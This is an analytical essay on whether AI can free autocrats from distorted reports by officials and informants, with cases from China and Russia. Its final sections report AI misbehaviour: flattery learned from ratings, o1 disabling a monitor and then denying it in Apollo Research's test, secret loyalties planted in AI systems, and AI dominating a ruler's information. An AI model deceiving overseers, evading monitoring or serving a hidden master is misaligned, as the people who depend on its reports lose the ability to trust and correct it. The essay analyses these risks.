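In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China. Part of the department's job was to read local people's complaints online and report them to the province. Pan and Chen found 643 of its monitoring reports among the emails. Some had gone to the province and others had stayed inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what the department noticed with what it passed on.

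Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them upward. In one, residents complained about a foul-smelling rubbish station. In another, village doctors said that a county health department had charged 98 of them 250 yuan each for an exam that should have been free. According to Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China’s anti-corruption drive* (2018), 28 percent of complaints concerned wrongdoing by the government, and the department sent only 31 percent of these upward. If both percentages refer to the 1,412 complaints, it sent about 46 percent of the rest.

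The department was especially protective of its leaders' friends. It was less likely to report wrongdoing in counties where the prefecture's leaders had been born or had worked than in other counties. A provincial official could have checked all the complaints he received, found them all genuine and still had a misleading picture of the prefecture. Pan and Chen think officials are less likely to be punished for leaving things out than for inventing figures, because they can say that they did send reports.

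The department had good reason to please the prefecture's leaders, because they decided whether its head won promotion. The provincial propaganda department did not.

Most of the complaints were on public websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have read them there, but it relied on the prefecture to do so, and the prefecture was not independent of the people in the complaints. Pan pointed out that even when computers analyse the data, "there is still someone writing a report".

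The emails come from a single prefecture, and its officials may have told the province more by telephone. But its leaders' career incentives were common. In 45 of the 54 other prefectures Pan and Chen looked at, the leaders had the same party rank relative to their provincial superiors.

### Air monitors that report automatically

China's central government sets environmental targets for local officials, who for years also reported the pollution readings. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) looked for signs of cheating in the readings from 2001 to 2010. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if pollution was below a cut-off. Honest readings should be about as common just above the cut-off as just below it, so a sharp break there suggests that someone has been adjusting the numbers. About half of the cities had suspicious breaks in their PM10 figures, which measure small particles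 in the air.

China later switched to automatic monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the switch to estimate how much officials had been hiding. Cities automated on different days, and the paper makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch, a method called regression discontinuity. Actual pollution should be about the same on either side of the date, so a sudden jump in the readings must come from the change in how the city measured or reported pollution.

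Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were correct, a city that had reported 100 should have reported 135, so it had left out about a quarter of its pollution. Some of the jump could come from differences between the old and new instruments. But half of the cities had already produced suspicious figures, so much of the jump probably came from officials no longer being able to adjust the readings.

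The public also learned from the new readings. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. A ruler who automates reporting to check on his officials may also show citizens what those officials had been hiding, much as a free press would.

### How officials interfere with monitors

An automatic monitor measures only the air around it, so officials can influence the result by choosing where to measure. Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public* reports that Beijing authorities shut down roadside monitoring stations before the Olympics to make the city's air look better. Officials who can reach a monitor could also cover its inlet with cloth or spray water beside it, so that it accurately measures unusually clean air.

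Some misreporting seems to have continued. Respiratory Therapy's *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a comparison between local governments' stations and monitors that American embassies and consulates ran in five large cities. The readings differed significantly, and the local stations tended to underreport pollution when the air was bad, which is when officials had most to hide. The comparison was possible only because someone outside the local government also measured the air.

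### Zero Trust and the officials who switched it off

Bribes leave traces in bank accounts, property registers and contracts, and an official would find it hard to alter all of them. South China Morning Post's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* describes an AI system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies to find these traces. Zero Trust could search more than 150 government databases for events such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a government contract. It estimated the chance that corruption was involved and alerted the authorities if it was high enough. It could also use satellite images to check whether a funded village road had been built.

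Between 2012 and early 2019, Zero Trust helped catch 8,721 government employees. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. It is hard to tell how many of them investigators would have caught without it. The trial covered about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, and the party's wider campaign disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people in the same years. A proportional share would be 14,000, although the trial areas were poor and isolated and may have had fewer officials than average. The researchers said the system was usually right but gave no figure for false positives, and one admitted that it was bad at explaining its conclusions.

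The researchers limited the trial to 30 counties and cities far from the centres of power to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, turned the system off. One researcher suggested that officials there "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Some officials elsewhere objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases.

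None of the local authorities answered the newspaper's questions, so the only explanation for the shutdowns comes from the researchers. It is believable, because a party disciplinary official in Xiushui county, where the system was still in use, said that no officials there were willing to hand over the data, though they usually did after "a bit of pressure". Local governments could stop Zero Trust because it needed their data and their permission to operate. A ruler can't use a bank's records, even if they are hard to falsify, when the officials he wants to investigate can cut off his system's access to them.

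### Red health codes in Henan

During the COVID pandemic, the colour of a health code on a person's phone, usually green, yellow or red, could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. In 2022, customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts how local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red remotely to stop them from travelling to a protest.

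Anyone in Beijing who looked only at the database would have mistaken people with a grievance about their savings for people who might spread a virus. Local protests over money are one way the central government learns that something is wrong, so the officials could also have kept it from learning about the banks. Automation helped them because the checkpoints enforced a red code regardless of why it had been assigned.

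According to the same article, local authorities may suppress a system's alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. A false entry in a database may also be more convincing than a false report, because it looks like a measurement.

### What machines can report on their own

A ruler can learn some facts with little cooperation from local officials. A satellite can photograph a road whether or not county officials want it to, and banks routinely record transfers. Such records are most trustworthy when someone other than the official under scrutiny runs the equipment and holds the data. Other facts depend on a person at some point, even if they end up in a database.

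| What the ruler wants to know | Source | Who can still distort it |
|---|---|---|
| How polluted a city is | Automatic monitors | Whoever chooses the sites or can reach the equipment |
| Whether a village has its new road | Satellite images | Almost nobody, but the images may not show shoddy work |
| Whether an official takes bribes | Bank and property records | Officials who use cash or withhold databases |
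| Whether a traveller is an infection risk | Health codes | Anyone who can change a code |
| What people complain about | Posts on national websites | Whoever selects and summarises the posts |
| Why a policy failed | Officials' explanations | Everyone who might take the blame |

Better measurement can also lead officials to neglect what nobody measures. If a mayor's promotion depends on PM10 readings, he may clean the streets around the monitors and ignore a polluted river that nobody monitors. The readings would be accurate, but the ruler would be wrong to conclude that the city was well run.

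### What large language models change

Much of what officials send upward is text, such as inspection reports, meeting minutes and explanations for missed targets. A pollution monitor doesn't help with these, and rulers have never had enough trustworthy people to read them all. Large language models can do much of that reading.

The province in Pan and Chen's study could now have a model read every public complaint about the prefecture and write its own summary. The volume would be manageable, since one of the department's reports might cover fewer than 200 posts. The model would have no career reason to leave out the complaints about corruption. In the grain example, the capital could read the township's original report of 110 tonnes instead of the 146 tonnes reported after three higher levels had raised the figure. The 110 tonnes would still include the township's own exaggeration.

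A model can also compare documents that nobody has had time to compare. If a county claims 146 tonnes of grain but its storage and transport records account for only 100, the model may detect the difference. China is trying something similar with public contracts. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, the country's economic planning agency and seven other agencies have issued guidelines for using AI to check bidding documents for irregularities and supervise the committees that choose the winners.

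In Zhejiang province, AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects. Investigators then found that an administrator, Feng Jiang, had taken bribes to pay off committee members, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The account comes from the state broadcaster, which had little reason to feature the system's failures. But it is sensible to have software pick out a few suspicious contracts from far too many to read, and then have people look for proof.

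Dishonest officials can use language models too. An official who invented a harvest used to risk contradicting himself in the paperwork. He can now have a model write matching storage records, delivery notes and minutes, and check them for contradictions before he sends them. Comparing his documents would then reveal very little. The ruler would need records that the official could not write, such as a railway's freight log, or someone to inspect the granary.

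Someone also has to tell the ruler's model what to include. Even a reasonable instruction, such as leaving out unproven accusations, could remove most complaints about corruption, because few citizens can prove what an official did with the money. A superior can at least read the instruction, change it and run the same posts again, which he cannot do with a clerk's private judgment. But if the whole country uses one system, a bad instruction will hide the same kind of complaint everywhere. The propaganda department that Pan and Chen studied protected its own leaders' friends, so a department in another prefecture would have protected different people.

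## Does a ruler with AI still need human intermediaries?

Officials and informants can mislead a ruler, and he also has to keep them content. If only the police chief can tell him who is plotting, the chief can ask for money, jobs for his relatives and some say in policy. If AI supplied the same information, the ruler might no longer have to give him these things. The effects would go well beyond the quality of his information, because the need to please other people is one of the few limits on what a dictator can do.

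### Where an intermediary's power comes from

The argument starts with a ruler's need for things that only other people can supply, including information. Because these people can withhold or distort it, he has to reward them and avoid policies they would refuse to accept. Once a machine supplies the same thing, they can no longer pressure him by withholding it, so he can pay them less and ignore more of their objections.

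Selectorate theory explains a government's policies by the size of its "winning coalition", the supporters a ruler must keep satisfied. A ruler with a small coalition can satisfy it with private favours, while one who needs many supporters has to provide public services. If AI lets a ruler manage with fewer supporters, the theory implies that everyone else will get less. Xu's finding that welfare spending grew more slowly where Chinese police had better databases is consistent with this, though Xu explains it in terms of the threat from protesters.

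Suppose, for illustration, that the police chief's reports are worth 100 to the ruler, and those of his next best source, army intelligence, are worth 30. The ruler would lose 70 by dismissing the chief, so the chief can demand up to 70. If an AI system can produce reports worth 80, the chief can demand at most 20.

This assumes that the system works without him. Suppose instead that it relies mainly on reports from his officers, and that the ruler can't get this information elsewhere. The system alone is worth 20 to the ruler, the reports alone are worth 40, and the two together are worth 100. Before the ruler had AI, he would have lost 40 if the officers had stopped reporting. Now he would lose 80, so AI has doubled what they can demand.

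Officers can demand it only if they act together, because the ruler can easily replace any one of them. The same was true of the Stasi's 189,000 informants, none of whom could have left East Germany's leaders uninformed by quitting alone. Replacing them with software would have saved the party money and embarrassment but removed hardly anyone with real power over the party.

AI can also weaken the position of people it does not replace. Suppose an official could steal 10, and the ruler deters him by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere. The official loses this extra pay if he is caught. If the ruler catches one thief in five, the extra pay has to be at least 50, so that the official's expected loss is at least the 10 he could steal. If AI helps the ruler catch four in five, 12.5 is enough. The official keeps his job, but the ruler can cut his extra pay to a quarter of what it was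 and still deter him from stealing.

### Replacing soldiers and allies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, takes the argument furthest. It notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could control robots would let a ruler replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him take power, and use AI to pursue his goals far into the future.

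Forethought compares AI to oil because a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less economic reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Oil-rich dictators already seem to care less about what they could learn from voters and newspapers.

According to the report, AI is unlikely to obey leaders unconditionally by default, because there will probably be pressure to make government systems follow the law and ethical norms as well. The report also warns that a leader could overcome this pressure, especially in a crisis. An established dictator would face much less of it.

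An AI system that only supplies information would remove a small part of the dependence that Forethought describes. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army refused to keep using force against the population, as Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. By then Ceaușescu knew what people thought of him, and better information about them would not have made the soldiers shoot. Amodei similarly argues, in a passage that Truex quotes, that autocrats still depend on other people to carry out repression, and that many of those people will refuse to go beyond certain limits of cruelty. These limits do not always hold, as the killings in Iran in January 2026 showed, but a ruler cannot be sure in advance where they lie.

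Robots that could replace soldiers would remove this uncertainty. A ruler might not need many of them, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those troops could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated guard might similarly protect a palace against a mutiny, though it could not police a whole country. Forethought also stresses that its scenarios require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Rulers still need soldiers, although software has advanced a great deal since then.

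### What intermediaries do besides report

The intermediaries between a ruler and his subjects do more than pass on information, and AI can do some of their jobs much better than it can do others.

| Job | What AI can take over | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Messages, payments, movements | Conversations that no device records |
| Interpret it | Most reading, comparing and summarising | Judging a quarrel from having lived among the people involved |
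| Persuade | Drafting speeches and answering complaints | Calming an angry neighbour who trusts the visitor |
| Enforce | Blocking posts, accounts and tickets | Making arrests and controlling crowds |
| Vouch for others | Checking records and past conduct | Staking a career on a colleague's loyalty |
| Take the blame | Very little | Losing office when a policy fails |

In *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal, the political scientist Arash Beidollahkhani argues that AI has amplified networks of human informants instead of replacing them. Technology may find patterns, he writes, but people still interpret information, report suspicious behaviour and enforce social norms. His point about interpretation seems the weakest, because large language models can already do much of that work. His point about social norms is stronger,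 because people watch what they say around a colleague who might report them, even if he never reports anyone.

AI can take over some of the work of persuasion, but a ruler still needs people for the rest. In ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a former Communist Youth League organiser says that by the end of 2025 DeepSeek was writing more than 80 percent of the organisation's speeches and meeting summaries. But Bob Chen, whom the article also quotes, says that most of a Chinese bureaucrat's work is interpersonal. Low-ranking officials win local support for policies, and more senior ones manage relations between agencies. By taking over the paperwork, AI may give officials more time for this work.

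Some enforcement no longer needs an officer present. By the end of 2018, Chinese courts had blocked 17.46 million attempts by blacklisted people to buy plane tickets and 5.47 million attempts to buy high-speed train tickets, according to Deng, Demes and Chen in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*. A booking system can refuse a ticket without relying on a clerk who might sympathize with the customer, but it cannot detain someone who travels by car.

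Vouching is hard to automate. A general who recommends a colonel will suffer if the colonel rebels, so his recommendation is some evidence that he trusts the colonel. A high loyalty score from software lacks this evidence because software can't be punished for being wrong. The score could still be useful to a ruler who suspects the general of recommending only his own friends.

Officials also protect a ruler by taking the blame. If a mayor enforces an unpopular rule badly, the ruler can dismiss him and appear to be on the public's side. If the ruler's own AI system enforces the rule in every city, people have fewer others to blame. The ruler might blame the company that built the system, but he would be admitting that he had let that company run the country's cities.

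### China's neighbourhood grids

China has been combining people and software on a huge scale for about twenty years. In 2004 the Dongcheng district of Beijing divided itself into small areas called grids and put a team in charge of each. Other places copied it, and by about 2020 China had more than a million grids on paper, as Pei explains in *Grid Management*. Most have about 1,000 residents. A grid attendant visits households, keeps a register of who lives there, settles disputes, and reports anything from a missing manhole cover to a planned petition. Attendants are not informants in the usual sense, because their neighbours know who they are. Residential blocks typically display their photographs and contact details, according to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*.

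The attendants send their reports through a phone app, but they have much the same reasons to distort them as officials who wrote on paper. In 2019 the township of Chonggang, in the north-western region of Ningxia, told each attendant to visit at least ten households a week and "key petitioners" every day. Attendants also had to report at least one incident a week, and the township would penalise them if their poor work led to collective petitions or protests. So attendants have to find an incident even in a quiet week, and they have a reason to play down a march their neighbours are planning.

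Deng and colleagues describe both kinds of distortion. Grassroots officials may exaggerate or invent minor problems, such as poor hygiene in restaurants, so that they can "solve" them and improve their performance ratings. To avoid punishment, they may also leave out serious incidents such as mass protests. The app delivers these reports to the command centre instantly but does not make them more accurate.

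Software can also check on the attendants. In Shanghai's Jing'an district, they wear wristbands that connect to sensors along their patrol routes, so a computer can track where they have been. Such monitoring makes it easier to keep officials honest. It can catch an attendant who stayed at home and claimed to have visited ten families, but not one who visited all ten and left out what the angriest family told her.

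Local governments have a strong financial reason to prefer machines. Pei calculates that Hebei province's 100,000 grid directors and 123,000 attendants would cost 6.1 billion yuan a year if they all received the reported salaries. Few neighbourhoods or districts can afford their share, so many give new titles to people who already work for neighbourhood committees. In Dazhou, Sichuan, only 3 percent of attendants were paid and full-time. Pei concludes that most of the country's grids were probably neighbourhood committees under another name.

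A resident of Henan province told Radio Free Asia (*China ramps up surveillance of residents through video cameras*, 2025) that local governments install digital equipment partly because they cannot pay their grid workers. He said they also recruit volunteers, such as older people with free time, who monitor what their neighbours say during seemingly friendly conversations. If he is right, cameras and unpaid neighbours have each replaced some paid staff. The Beibei district of Chongqing has installed 27,900 cameras but still coordinates more than 10,000 party members as volunteers. Its party secretary told the national legislature in March 2025 that "the key to governance lies in people".

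Newer AI projects would make the grid workers' reports more useful. China Media Project found Chinese patents and proposals for systems that predict unrest from cameras, social media and reports by grid workers or social services. In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports on a person's "long-term emotional states", among other things. A university in Chongqing designed a system that would rate a petitioner as high risk if he had been out of steady work for over a year or had not left home for a week. Someone who knows the household could supply such details more easily than a camera. It is unclear whether the authorities will fully deploy any of these systems.

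During the COVID pandemic, the Chinese government relied heavily on both software and people. Health codes rated each person's risk automatically, but police and guards had to check the codes at gates, and grid attendants had to bring food and medicine to people in lockdown. In Pinghu, a city in Zhejiang province, the government set up 162 temporary party organisations in January 2020. By the end of February it had also stationed 709 officials in local companies.

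Local staff still affected the results. In *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, Chen and Zhan (2025) compared four urban and rural communities during the pandemic. They argue that research that looks only at the central state's capacity misses crucial variation in how grassroots authorities carried out surveillance. If the software had made these authorities unimportant, we would expect much less variation.

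The new equipment has not obviously made their work easier. The Diplomat (2023) reports widespread complaints about the grid system, especially from officials in remote areas. Xi Jinping promotes the system as part of the "Fengqiao Experience", a Mao-era method of settling conflicts locally. One official said his colleagues attend meetings to study Fengqiao and come out cursing it. Such systems also need people to produce much of the data they process. *Weaving the Net*, a study of the grid system in Shenzhen, calls the people who supply this information "data workers".

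The grid system therefore fits the example in which AI and people are worth more together than apart. But its workers have gained little power over the government, which can give their jobs to volunteers. Beidollahkhani may be right that AI will not replace human reporting, and the leverage argument may also be right that the people who report will have little hold on the ruler. The officials who decide what the local command centre sends to Beijing have more power.

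### Russia's wartime denunciations

Many of Russia's informers are volunteers. Anna Korobkova told The Japan Times (2023) that she had written 1,013 denunciations in just over a year after the invasion of Ukraine. Ekaterina Mizulina, head of the Safe Internet League, filed 148 reports in two years against bloggers, journalists and others, according to Meduza's *The state encourages it* (2024). Ara, a Catalan newspaper, reports a survey in which 24 percent of Russians said they would report neighbours who criticised the war or the army. Another 20 percent preferred not to answer, and some of the 24 percent may have thought it safer to say yes.

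The state receives far more of these reports than it can use. Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026) gives figures from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, on the calls and messages it received in 2025 about alleged offences of all kinds.

| | Reports received | "Operationally significant" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hotline | 68,785 | 455 | 0.7% |
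| Regional departments | 77,772 | 15,233 | 19.6% |
| Total | 146,557 | 15,688 | 10.7% |

The gap between the two rows is so large that the offices may have sorted reports by different standards. Either way, FSB officers had to handle about eight reports of little use for every one that mattered to them.

Even for political cases, informers may be less important than the publicity about them suggests. Paper, a news outlet, counted 110 politically motivated cases that began in St Petersburg between March 2022 and November 2023, and found information that an informer's report had led to 18 of them. Others began with camera footage, such as of people writing on walls, or with police officers who saw the offence. The true number could be higher than 18, because the count relies on what the courts' press service published. A spokesman for OVD-Info, an organisation that tracks political persecution,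 told Ara that there had been "a significant increase" in cases that began with an informer reporting an opponent of the war.

Informers' private motives are as common a problem as they were in the past. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that in July 2023 a colleague struck Yaroslav Levchenko, a fisherman in Kamchatka, on the head, then told the police about Levchenko's anti-war views to try to avoid prosecution. The police arrested Levchenko in August. They learned of an opinion that no camera would have picked up, but they also let an accused man use them against his victim.

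AI could help the police sort such reports by checking whether the accuser had a dispute with the accused and flagging people like Korobkova who write hundreds of letters. But AI could also make the sorting much harder. According to Window on Eurasia (2026), a *Komsomolskaya Pravda* journalist tested one of the companies that now help people file denunciations. The company offered, for a fee, to "thoroughly vet" her target's social media accounts and make trouble for him with the police. A language model could search the accounts and write a convincing complaint for almost nothing, so anyone with a grudge could send dozens.

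The Russian government is expanding its digital surveillance. The Institute for the Study of War describes an escalating campaign of internet censorship in 2025 and 2026 and a new state-controlled surveillance system. As this system grows, the government should need fewer volunteers to report online posts, because the system can find them. Volunteers will still be the main source for what people say in a kitchen or a classroom.

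The government may keep encouraging denunciations even when it learns nothing from them, because they frighten people into silence and give supporters of the war a way to take part in it. A ruler with better software can therefore still have good reasons to keep his informers, though the information they provide will matter less.

### Watching the inner circle

Grid attendants and angry neighbours mostly watch ordinary people, but ordinary people rarely overthrow dictators. Svolik studied dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election, and could determine how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders, meaning members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205 (68 percent). Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins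 killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

These figures probably understate the importance of the public, since insiders may remove a ruler because they expect protesters to overthrow him and them together. Coups have also become less common in recent decades. Even so, a ruler who used AI only to measure public opinion would neglect the insiders, who are the people most likely to remove him.

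False alarms are a much smaller problem when a system screens a small elite than when it looks for ten threats among a million people. Suppose that 5 of the 200 most powerful people in a country are plotting, and that a system flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average it will flag about five plotters and two loyal people, so about 72 percent of the flags will be right. The ruler can have trusted officers investigate all seven. Even two mistakes may be too many, though, if one of them turns a loyal general into an enemy.

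Surveillance also makes it harder to recruit plotters. Suppose a coup needs six recruits, each with a 10 percent chance of betraying it. The chance that all six stay silent is 53 percent. If surveillance adds a separate 20 percent chance of discovering each recruitment attempt, the plot's chance of escaping detection falls to 14 percent.

Real insiders would be harder to catch than these numbers suggest. Ministers and generals have innocent reasons to meet, and they know a lot about what the state can intercept. The plotters may include the head of the security service that runs the system. A ruler who learns of a plot also needs somebody willing to arrest the plotters, and Zhivkov fell even though he knew about the plot against him.

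Surveillance could also weaken a ruler's allies before it catches anyone. Svolik argues that the only effective deterrent to a dictator taking more than his agreed share of power is his allies' threat to replace him. If he gets away with this several times, he can become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Stalin, who held power until he died of a stroke, is an example. Allies who cannot speak to one another safely cannot make a credible threat, so a ruler who could read all their messages might become an established autocrat sooner.

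If a ruler announces that every minister must carry a monitored phone from next year, ministers who fear for their future have a reason to move against him this year. Installing the system could put him in great danger, even if it might make him very secure once it worked. He would do better to introduce it quietly, or to present it as protection against foreign spies.

Another way to prevent coups, Svolik writes, is to give the ruler and his allies more information about each other. Committees that meet regularly under formal rules let the allies see whether the ruler is keeping to the agreement, which makes them less likely to rebel because of a misunderstanding. AI surveillance that only the ruler can see does not reassure them. If a minister who fears arrest quietly asks his colleagues what they have heard, the system may flag his questions as the beginnings of a plot.

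### An adviser with no career to protect

Margaret Roberts told Truex that AI might reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance, because a government could get information from a machine instead of from people whose incentives differ from its own. A language model has no career or family to protect by withholding bad news, but it can still give false or misleading reports for other reasons.

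AI models can flatter their users because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A ruler could cause the same problem in his own system. Suppose his staff adjust it every month to raise the scores he gives its briefings. If he scores briefings that praise his policies slightly higher, the system will gradually learn to praise them without anyone telling it to lie, and his staff may see his satisfaction as a success.

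The ruler could instead score briefings on whether their predictions came true. A briefing that predicted calm in a city would lose points if workers there went on strike a week later. This would work for strikes, which are hard to miss, but less well for questions such as whether the public respects him. He would also have to reward reports that annoyed him, and a ruler who could do that might already have honest human advisers.

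AI systems have also misreported their own actions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 model in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). In one artificial test, the testers told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and let it discover that a monitoring mechanism stood in its way. The model sometimes tried to switch the mechanism off, and when asked about its actions afterwards, it mostly denied them. The testers could tell these denials were false because they had a record of what the model had done. A dictator's security ministry might have fewer people able to investigate and less reason to tell him what they found.

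Someone could also deliberately build a system to serve another person in secret, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. Such a system would do its work well and pass its tests, then give misleading advice when it mattered. For example, it might report accurately on every general except the one its builder supports. Because it was right about the others, the ruler would trust it when it reported nothing suspicious about that one.

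According to an April 2025 report from Forethought, researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects more capable AI to make secret loyalties easier to insert and possibly much harder to find. Once one system had such a loyalty, its owner could order it to build the same loyalty into its successors. Detection methods will improve too, so it is uncertain whether the people hiding loyalties or the people looking for them will have the advantage. The outcome may depend on whether inspectors have AI as capable as the AI the builders have.

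### The people who build and run the system

A ruler who replaces his informants with AI still depends on the people who make it work. China's government already relies on companies this way. It tells them what they must not publish, and they do the censoring. Jennifer Pan described this arrangement to Truex as "delegated censorship". ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had more than 3,000 censors in the city of Jinan alone, according to a 2019 investigation that Deng and colleagues cite. The government also has to supervise the companies. Its internet regulators formally summoned firms for warnings 678 times in 2016 and 2,003 times in 2017.

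AI could replace most of the 3,000 censors, but it would make the remaining staff more important. If one censor in 3,000 secretly let through criticism of the party, hardly anyone would notice. An engineer who changed the instructions of a system that had replaced them all could let such criticism through everywhere at once. Similarly, a ruler who replaced thousands of informants with one surveillance system would depend much more on each of the few people able to alter it than on any one informant, so each of them could demand more.

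A ruler could protect himself by buying systems from several independent builders and comparing their reports, much as communist Bulgaria compared reports from its party, police and news agency. Forethought similarly advises democratic governments to obtain military AI from more than one provider. But if the builders all start from the same model or train on the same censored text, their systems will tend to make the same mistakes. The ruler would also have to pay several groups of experts and trust someone to explain why their systems disagreed.

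Harari argued in 2018 that AI might favour tyranny, but he later emphasised how it could threaten the tyrant. SuperSummary's guide to his later book *Nexus* summarises his argument that dictators control people through fear and punishment, which do not work on software. Powerful subordinates have sometimes isolated a ruler and governed through him by controlling what he learned, and an AI system that dominated the flow of information could do the same. Harari therefore calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". He considers this kind of algorithmic takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion, and thinks that in an authoritarian regime it would only require the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

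The Roman emperor Tiberius faced this danger with a human adviser. While he lived on Capri, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the information that reached him from Rome. Tiberius is said to have learned of Sejanus's ambitions from a letter that a relative sent by a trusted messenger. Whether or not the story is true, it shows that a ruler in that position needs a source his main adviser does not control.

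Harari's argument is strongest if AI systems come to pursue their own aims, which is possible but uncertain. A weaker version doesn't depend on such aims, because a system that has learned to please the ruler, or that an engineer has tampered with, could also leave him ignorant of what was happening if he no longer listened to anyone else.

A ruler could keep some human advisers to check the AI, but frightened advisers would be reluctant to contradict it. An official who overrules a warning about a suspect will be in trouble if the suspect later attacks the government, while one who follows a false warning can say he trusted the ruler's own system. The ruler would have to protect and reward people for disagreeing with his AI, and they would then have some of the same power over him as the advisers the AI replaced.
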